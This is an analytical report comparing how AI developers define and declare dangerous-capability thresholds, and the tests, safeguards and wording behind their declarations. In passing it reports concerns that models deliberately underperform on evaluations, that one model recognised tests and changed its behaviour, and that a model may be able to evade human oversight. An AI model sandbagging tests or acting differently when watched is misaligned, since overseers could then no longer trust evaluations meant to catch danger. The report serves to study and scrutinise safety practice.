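# Why some AI developers declare dangerous-capability thresholds reached and others do not, and what this does to incentives

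## What does a developer commit itself to when it declares a threshold reached?

A frontier safety framework names the dangerous abilities that a developer of advanced AI models will test for and sets out what the developer will do if a model has them. Most frameworks cover the ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

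A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and protecting the model's weights (the trained parameters that in effect are the model). A developer declares a threshold reached when it says publicly that a model has reached it, or that it cannot show the model to be below it. Some developers have made such declarations, and others have released strong models without any. Comparing them requires knowing what a declaration commits each developer to, which varies a good deal.

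METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, nine with capability thresholds. Lawmakers have built on the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. Both leave developers to set the thresholds themselves.

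### Who writes, tests and decides

In most cases the developer itself writes the definitions, runs the tests (sometimes with outside experts), interprets the results and decides on release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the rating. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which it does not name.

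Outsiders have little say in this. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in governing the company, asks for one, or if a risk report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and withholds important information from the public. A finding about biological weapons does not trigger a review by itself. Anthropic can also change its thresholds without outside agreement. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and redrew the threshold for novel weapons in one and the threshold for automated research in another. Its stated reasons for these changes may well be good. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

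### From threat scenario to release

Meta's procedure is a useful example because Meta publishes numerical cut-offs for cyberattacks, which is unusual. It begins with a threat scenario in which criminals use an AI system to break into a company's network and hold it to ransom, or steal its trade secrets, at far less cost than they could without it. Meta bases the threshold on this scenario, rating a model high if its release could "substantially contribute" to such an attack.

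Testers then give a version of the model without safeguards ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If its success rate stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does no further tests. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high, holds back the release and moves on to harder tests, such as taking over a simulated corporate network of many machines without setting off the standard alarms. One complete success on these tests can confirm the high rating. The executives weigh the evidence and assign the level. Engineers add safeguards, testers attack them, and the executives decide whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is low enough for release.

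Other developers follow roughly the same order but give far fewer numbers. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so the decision relies on judgement.

### The levels and their duties

The table lists the levels of four developers from the frameworks above, and the position of xAI (2026), the maker of Grok. Anthropic's policy does not number its two chemical and biological thresholds. CB-1 and CB-2 are shorthand for them, similar to the labels in *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the policy.

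| Developer | Level | Meaning | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 | A package of safeguards, formerly due when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction | Protect weights against theft; control access; filter and monitor use; respond quickly to jailbreaks (tricks that get round refusals) |
| | CB-1 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, known chemical or biological weapons | Keep up or improve the ASL-3 protections |
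| | CB-2 | Can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI | High | Significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | Security controls during development; safeguards before release |
| | Critical | Opens a new kind of route to severe harm | Safeguards during development; halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
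| Google | Alert threshold | The model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment | Assess how close it is; draw up a response plan |
| | Tracked Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm | Proportionate safeguards; a review of residual risk |
| | Critical Capability Level | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of severe harm | The same, plus a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) and a recommended level of security |
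| Meta | Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | May release; no safeguards specific to these scenarios |
| | High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Restrict access to weights; release only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| | Critical | Continued development could contribute, or release could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard would prevent it | As for high; continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
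| xAI | No named level | Its rules on accepting risk refer to "risk tiers" and thresholds without defining them | Proceed only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |

ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, describes protections, whereas the other labels describe abilities or risks. Readers of an ASL-3 announcement learn which protections Anthropic has switched on, but they have to look elsewhere for its finding about the model.

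Anthropic has also changed how strongly it commits itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, reasoning that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. At CB-2, it recommends that developers guard their weights to roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's five-level scale, but for itself it promises protection of at least ASL-3 strength over a wider set of uses. A CB-2 declaration would therefore bind the company to less than it thinks the danger calls for across the industry.

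On paper, OpenAI attaches the heaviest duty, a halt, to the Critical level. But a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond at that level and sets no degree of assurance that its safeguards must meet. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that the first framework also had Low and Medium levels. Now that these are gone, the public no longer sees when a model is approaching High.

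Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with the tools the person already has, so it depends on which tools count. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Under all three definitions, a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's free model already gives the same help. Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk a release adds given the models and tools already available. Google considers it only later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

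### Four statements that sound alike

"Reached" is the plainest of them. The developer holds that the evidence shows the model to have the ability.

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold is reporting the limits of its own tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used this wording in August about Astra, then an unreleased model. This kind of declaration is precautionary, and it follows naturally from a rule that puts the burden of proof on showing safety. Anthropic adopted such a rule in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. That case gets harder to make as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, but that ruling the threshold out took assessments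 "more subjective than we would like". A developer that acts on this doubt takes on the same safeguards as one with proof that its model has reached the threshold, though it makes a much weaker claim about the model.

Google uses "alert threshold reached" as an early warning. It sets this test level below the Critical Capability Level to leave time before a later model reaches that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google has to investigate and make a plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, the plan may include raising the alert threshold. Google can therefore declare an alert threshold reached without adding new safeguards.

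"High before safeguards, moderate after" combines two judgements made at different times. The first is a rating of the model's risk with the safeguards off, and this is the declaration. The second is a rating of the risk that remains with them on. A news report that includes only "moderate" omits the finding that resembles OpenAI's High. The second rating also depends on how effective the safeguards have to be. Meta's illustrative bar for biology is at least 80 per cent refusals or safe answers on the BioTIER test, and 40 per cent under a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the attacking prompts and still meet the bar, though Meta says it may raise it where the risk is greater.

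### One invented model, five findings

Suppose a developer tests a model, M, for help with biological weapons. M beats most specialists on written questions about laboratory problems. Science graduates with M write better plans for producing a known agent than graduates with a search engine, but the plans still have gaps, and no one has tested whether the graduates would succeed at the bench. M adds little to the work of experts on a novel agent. With safeguards on, it refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and 70 per cent when testers use known jailbreaks. From the published definitions, the five companies would probably word their findings as follows:

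- Anthropic would write that it cannot rule out CB-1, that M is below CB-2, and that it is releasing M with ASL-3 protections.
- OpenAI would treat M as High in biology, as a precaution. Its baseline of 2021 makes a lower finding hard to defend.
- Google would report that M has reached the alert threshold for weapons uplift, and would go on to examine whether it has reached the Tracked or the Critical level too.
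- Meta would rate M high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them, since the refusal rates clear its illustrative bar.
- xAI would state that it finds the risk acceptable with safeguards in place, with no level to name.

A reader who saw only these five announcements could easily think they described five different models. The third leaves open whether M has reached any threshold, and the last does not mention one, so counting declarations is a poor way to find out whose models are dangerous.

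### Safe because weak, or safe because guarded

A developer can call a model safe on two grounds. It can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability and so should be harmless whoever uses it, or it can grant that the model may have the ability and argue that safeguards will keep people from using it. Google makes this distinction in its release rules. A model below every capability level is acceptable because it should not have the dangerous abilities, while a model that has reached a level is acceptable only if Google judges the safeguards and the security of the weights to be adequate. OpenAI had based its confidence on its models' limitations, but wrote in April 2025 that it was about to move to the second ground.

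The two arguments need different evidence and fail for different reasons. The argument from low capability fails when testers don't draw out what the model can do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model might also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI lists as a research concern, and better tools may later draw more capability out of the same weights. The argument from safeguards fails when someone finds a reliable jailbreak or steals the weights, and the developer has to keep defending this argument for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic expects to meet its own standard for CB-1 continuously but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Evidence for one argument does not support the other, so even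 if M refused every dangerous request, that would not show that it lacks the capability.

The distinction matters most for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. The developer cannot recall the copies or enforce safeguards on them, and Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let others remove the model's safeguards. Google still allows itself to accept lower security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. For such releases, Meta commits to considering attackers who can retrain the model, and to training the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. If Meta planned to publish M's weights, the refusal rates of 95 and 70 per cent would matter very little. To reach "moderate after", Meta would have to show that a copy of M retrained to comply still gave an attacker no substantial help.

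## Which models have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declared, and on what evidence?

Anthropic made its first declaration in May 2025 and OpenAI in July, and Google reported its first alert for chemical and biological weapons in August. Each company wrote that it could not determine whether its model had reached the capability threshold, and added safeguards anyway. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made firmer claims, while Google has kept using weaker wording.

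| Date | Model | Danger | Status according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cannot rule out the need for ASL-3; ASL-4 ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert threshold reached; Critical Capability Level undecided, later "not met" |
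| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached; Critical Capability Level not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | High, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Critical |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Cyberattacks; biological weapons | Cannot rule out that it is approaching the Critical Capability Levels |

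### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to use its stronger ASL-3 protections before it had the test results. It had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but expected later models to come close. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore chose to put these protections on its next leading model even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start improving them early.

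The tests then gave Anthropic little reason to change its mind. In the main trial, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (released on the same day as Opus 4) 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied the score by 2.53. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

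Opus 4's result was on the safe side of the line, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule the threshold out. That seems right with groups this small. The averages have a margin of 13 points either way, and the ratio would have passed 2.8 if the control group had scored 22 per cent instead of 25. The trial could not have shown that Opus 4 was over the threshold either, because even a perfect score would have been only 4 times the control group's 25 per cent, which is below the upper line. Every participant's plan also contained a critical failure.

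The other biological tests disagreed with one another:

| Test | Anthropic's bar for concern | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, covering design and laboratory protocols | Below 50 per cent rules the threshold out; above 80 per cent points to ASL-3 | 83 and 72 per cent, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average, 22.1 per cent | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
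| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80 per cent, or 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that passes the checks of companies that sell it | A workable design that also gets through several checks | Never managed both |

One of these results exceeds its threshold, one comes from a test so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models, and the rest fall short. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, though Anthropic warns that the human grading was unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and found a substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, but in others they found errors that would have stopped many people. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed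 qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

Anthropic does not know how much a better plan on paper raises a person's chance of succeeding in a laboratory, where much depends on practical skill, and more testing of the same kind would not have told it. It estimates the real effect with a probabilistic model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, asks in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether the evaluations support the ASL-3 decision at all. One difficulty it notes is that models have come close to full marks on most of the published multiple-choice tests in biology. Once every recent model beats the experts on a test, the results are of very little use for telling which of them is dangerous.

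The decision therefore rested on judgement, as the treatment of Sonnet 4 shows. It scored 55 per cent and about 64 per cent on the two virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation, and Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. Opus 4 scored under the acceptable-risk line in the uplift trial, yet Anthropic concluded that it might have reached the threshold. Both conclusions may be sound, but a reader could not have worked out either from the scores and cut-offs alone.

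Anthropic still argued that Opus 4 was not capable enough to require ASL-4, the next level up, which concerned help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant biology tasks and could not complete them consistently. To the expert testers, it seemed unlikely to help specialists much with a new weapon. Anthropic called its threat models for this level preliminary, but thought the model was far from reaching it. No test result could have led to a declaration in cybersecurity, because Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tested Opus 4 on 39 hacking puzzles from a public benchmark. The model solved 22, and Anthropic judged that it was not catastrophically dangerous.

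The new safeguards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of prompting that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Separate language models, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, read requests and answers and block a narrow range of them, at first only those about biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for what the classifiers missed, and outside testers earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic can exempt organisations it has vetted. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below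 the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Earlier that year, OpenAI had placed two predecessors, o3 and o4-mini, below High in every category.

In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI concedes that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which is how it defines High capability in this domain. It treated the model as High anyway, because earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and this one was a little better. OpenAI's argument is that a series of small improvements can carry a model across the threshold even if no single improvement appears to do so.

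The scores fit this account. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than any earlier OpenAI model but scored below the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down, it beat the 80th percentile of such experts (63 per cent) but did not beat their consensus answers (80 per cent). On 350 virology questions it did no better than its predecessors. All these models, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40 per cent on the virology questions. OpenAI had never classified GPT-4o as High, so beating that average is unlikely to have been the threshold.

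ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mostly in its ability to search. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard questions that depend on finding and combining scattered publications. ChatGPT agent answered four of them, against an average of 1.5 for o3. But it failed, as o3 usually had, on 15 hard virology questions. Some of SecureBio's testing also went wrong. The agent stopped doing long searches partway through and began to answer after about fifteen seconds of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on two further tests. OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on capability, since better tools or prompts might improve them.

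OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to each spend three to five hours with a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This explains much of OpenAI's doubt, because the threshold concerns novices and the experts saw the largest benefit for people with more experience. But they also warned that the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent beginner.

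OpenAI then switched on the safeguards its framework requires for High capability. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same status, in nearly the same words.

### The firmer findings of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced its old threshold with two, CB-1 and CB-2 (see the table in the previous section), and found that its models had reached only the first. In June it wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift even well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists, and a model can speed up a well-funded team a great deal without replacing anybody on it. Deciding when help becomes replacement is again a matter of judgement, and the stakes are higher than they were for Opus 4.

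OpenAI moved fastest in cybersecurity. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent below High, on fairly clear evidence. Its testers built a simulated network for a small online shop and told the model to steal data from it. Neither ChatGPT agent nor any earlier model succeeded alone or with a rough plan of attack. They succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the solution code. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In August it wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

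Astra's status went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in less than four weeks, whereas the doubt about biology in ChatGPT agent remained for GPT-5. This is probably partly because cybersecurity is easier to test. A developer can have a model attack a copy of a network and see whether it gets in. Nobody can run the equivalent test with a dangerous pathogen, so developers rely instead on written plans, exam questions and experts' impressions.

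### Google's alerts

Google, by contrast, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level, and it has since reported the same of several other models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents, also records this status for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google gives Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro the same status, "alert threshold reached, Critical Capability Level not reached", although their scores on its hacking challenges differ widely. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved four of the 12 hardest problems in Google's original set. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that by November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the same 12. Google had meanwhile written 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those from start to finish. Google needed harder challenges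 once a model had solved nearly all the old ones, but the public learns from the label only that the model is between two thresholds, and no published score defines the upper one.

Google's first alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came with Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, states that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, and that Google needed more study to decide whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level. Deep Think gave more detailed answers than earlier models and offered uplift at some stages of some attacks. Google responded with measures to stop dangerous answers, usage monitoring, penalties for abusive accounts and jailbreak tests. It wrote that its protection of the weights already met level 2 on RAND's scale, the level its framework recommended for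 this threshold.

Google's position on Deep Think was essentially the same as Anthropic's on Opus 4. Google confirmed this in November, writing that it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the level, and that later analysis showed it had not. But Google used a technical term for its doubt, "alert threshold", while Anthropic wrote plainly in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections.

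Between August and November Google also changed the definition. The old level covered models that could significantly assist an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties. The new one requires uplift in particular reference scenarios that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, said in September that it had sharpened its definitions to single out the most critical threats. Under the new version Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and mostly better model than Deep Think, received a lower status because it did not reach even the alert threshold for these weapons. It had done significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions and about as well on virology.

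The lower status may still be right. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were accurate but seldom went beyond what is already on the web, and lacked the detail that an attacker with few resources would need. Outside testers thought it might save trained users time, but was sometimes worse than useless to people with less training. Google also kept its safeguards in place. But anyone following these alerts would see the danger appear to fall between August and November 2025, and would have to compare two versions of the framework to learn that part of the change came from a change in the definition.

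Google came closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's position with Gemini 4 Argon. It introduced the model on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*). The summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. It says the same about a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level for a model's ability to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means that the finding applies to the model before safeguards.

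Google says only that it cannot rule out that Argon is approaching a critical capability level (CCL), which is weaker than saying that Argon may have reached one. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro reserved a clearer phrase, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", for models that may already be there. However, the summary also mentions a potential for significant uplift in high-impact cyberattacks, a statement Google had not made about earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, takes the finding to mean that Argon has potentially crossed key thresholds, and calls Google's presentation of them sloppy and confusing. The second point is hard to dispute, because the 217-page report leaves unclear whether Argon is near the threshold or may be past it.

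### The dispute over "cannot rule out"

A company that says only that it "cannot rule out" a crossing never has to admit that its model crossed the company's own threshold. This matters most when a promise depends on the crossing. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, committed the company to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, having described the ASL-4 thresholds in general terms but without those warning tests. If Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, Anthropic would seem to have broken its promise. The "cannot rule out" wording would have let Anthropic argue that it was only treating the model as though it had reached ASL-3, so the promise was not yet due. Instead, it replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.

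The phrase also leaves out some of what the company believes about the risk. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview that the company's modelling suggested a person might be able to use the model to try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. That is considerably more alarming than saying the company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The phrase also fits any model that might be over the threshold, so readers can't use it to separate a model that barely raises the question from one that almost certainly has the ability. For example, OpenAI used nearly identical sentences for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with no indication of which was more dangerous.

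The usual reply is that proof comes too late to be useful. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and calls this kind of precaution essential. In biology, the best available evidence comes from trials that test whether a model helps with laboratory work. Novices have to work in a real laboratory, some with the model and some with only the internet. Panoplia Laboratories ran such a trial, funded by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had only preliminary results from the trial, and these were for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer that waited for proof of this quality would be releasing each model based on a study of its predecessor.

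Adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary also does less harm than adding them too late. Google added safeguards to Deep Think in August and later concluded that the model had been below the level, so some users probably met unnecessary refusals. If the model had instead reached the level, and Google had waited to find out before adding safeguards, a model able to help with mass-casualty weapons would have been available for months without the extra protection.

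This seems to me a decisive argument for early safeguards, and I know of no serious case for withholding them until a developer is sure. It is a much weaker argument for leaving the question open afterwards. A developer can add safeguards while still in doubt and later report how it resolved the doubt, as Google did for Deep Think, although the definition changed in between, which makes Google's answer harder to interpret.

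### From low capability to safeguards

Zach Stein-Perlman, who keeps a public scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in 2025 that these declarations had changed how companies argue that their models are safe. Until that spring, they had claimed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all saying that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, obtain biological weapons. From then on, their case for safety depended on preventing customers from misusing the models and preventing theft of the model weights.

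He had argued earlier that the companies' published tests did not support their claims of low capability in biology. If he was right, the 2025 declarations corrected those overstated claims and also reflected progress in the models. The declarations also raised the standard that safeguards had to meet, and he found large differences in what the companies had published about theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of how their classifiers work and decent evidence that they withstand attack, with Anthropic ahead. Google had published almost nothing, not even that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers.

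Stein-Perlman was more worried about theft. He thought level 3 on RAND's security scale was appropriate for the models of that time, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. Google claimed level 2, and he believed the claim but considered that level too low. OpenAI gave no details, and he guessed that it was slightly above level 2. Anthropic said it was protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, which he thought would be adequate if true. But the claim excluded employees who have, or can ask for, access to the systems that process the weights, an exception Anthropic added to its standard just before the standard took effect. An outsider who hacks such an employee's account may get the same access, so the exception could cover many more people than it appears to. He thought most of the danger would come from future models rather than those of 2025, and treated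 the safeguards mainly as a sign of whether the companies would be ready for them.

Google has since become much more forthcoming. Its report on Argon has separate chapters on how completely its safeguards cover cyber and weapons requests and how well they resist jailbreaks. Google calls Argon safe because of these safeguards, so their scores matter most. But thezvi found the description of the safeguards vague, apparently to protect trade secrets, and often could not tell what a reported score meant.

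## How did Meta go from no finding, to "high risk", to releasing the weights?

Until 2026 Meta was best known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, none of which it had publicly rated high risk. In April 2026 it published its first high-risk rating, for a new model called Muse Spark, and did not release that model's weights. In October it released the weights of a later version. Meta has given reasons for favoring open releases, but they don't explain why Muse Spark needed Meta's safeguards in April and could do without most of them by October.

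### The first framework and Llama 4

Meta published its first *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and rated risk as moderate, high or critical. Meta would not release a model rated high until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a model rated critical.

Two months later, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. In the model card, the short document accompanying the release, Meta wrote that the models introduced no plausible risk of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack, but it gave no scores. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it described the kind of tests it had run but not the results. It did not assign either model a risk level from its own framework.

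The card left out other details too. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on what they disclose, records that Meta gave the rough amount of training data for each model but did not name the specific public datasets. On biology, a reader in 2025 could not tell whether Meta had found Llama 4 harmless, had found a risk and not disclosed it, or had not reached a conclusion.

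### What changed in the April 2026 framework

Meta replaced this framework on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the old one. The main clauses compare as follows:

| Clause | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) |
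|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of human control over AI |
| Meaning of "high" | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling anyone to carry it out | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Duty at "high" | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only once validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
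| Meaning of "critical" | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and no safeguard would prevent it | The same, or continued development could itself substantially contribute to one |
| Duty at "critical" | Stop development | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Publication | Share information through model cards and research papers | Publish a preparedness report for each frontier release |

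The new framework is stricter in most respects but looser at the critical level, where Meta replaced an unconditional promise to stop with a judgement about acceptable risk. At the high level, the wording is more permissive, but the practical effect is much the same because both versions allow a release once the risk has been reduced.

The most important change for outsiders was probably Meta's promise to publish reports. These would include its rating before safeguards, the evidence for that rating, and its reasons for thinking the safeguards were good enough. Meta also promised to update a report promptly whenever a change in circumstances materially altered the risk, and gave moving a model from a closed deployment to an open release as one example.

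Two other rules matter for what happened in October. When Meta makes a minor change to a rated model, it presumes that the new version has the same rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. Meta also counts an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This baseline, like the other companies', excludes rivals' current models, so Meta can't give a model a lower rating on the grounds that a free one already gives the same help.

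### Muse Spark is "high" in biology

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, contains the first result under these rules. Meta tested the model on scientific skills with peaceful and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. It also tested for "bottlenecks", abilities that could help someone actually use a chemical or biological agent. On most of the biology tests, Muse Spark performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Google.

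Meta worded its finding in three ways. In the abstract, it wrote that Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities were "likely reaching" the high category. In the summary, it wrote that the model without safeguards "meets" the high threshold, and in the next paragraph that it was "unable to rule out" that a public release could materially contribute to the threat scenarios. The third wording is a precautionary declaration, like those Anthropic and OpenAI had made a year earlier, and "meets" is a much stronger claim. Meta had to add safeguards either way, which may be why it didn't settle on one wording.

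Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower because of three kinds of safeguard. The model refuses dangerous requests, Meta detects and deters people who keep trying, and it monitors behaviour over longer periods for signs of an attacker. On the BioTIER test, the refusal rate was 98 per cent, far above Meta's illustrative bar of 80. Meta measured this with the deployed system's defences running, so it concluded only that the risk was acceptable "for release in Meta AI", its own chatbot.

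Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk moderate or lower, even without safeguards, because the model showed limited hacking ability. It solved 65 per cent of a public set of hacking puzzles at the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of a set of harder simulated attacks. This argument fails if the model deliberately does badly in tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had seen. Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous abilities. It also found little sign of deliberate underperformance, but conceded that a sophisticated enough model could make deliberately poor results look credible.

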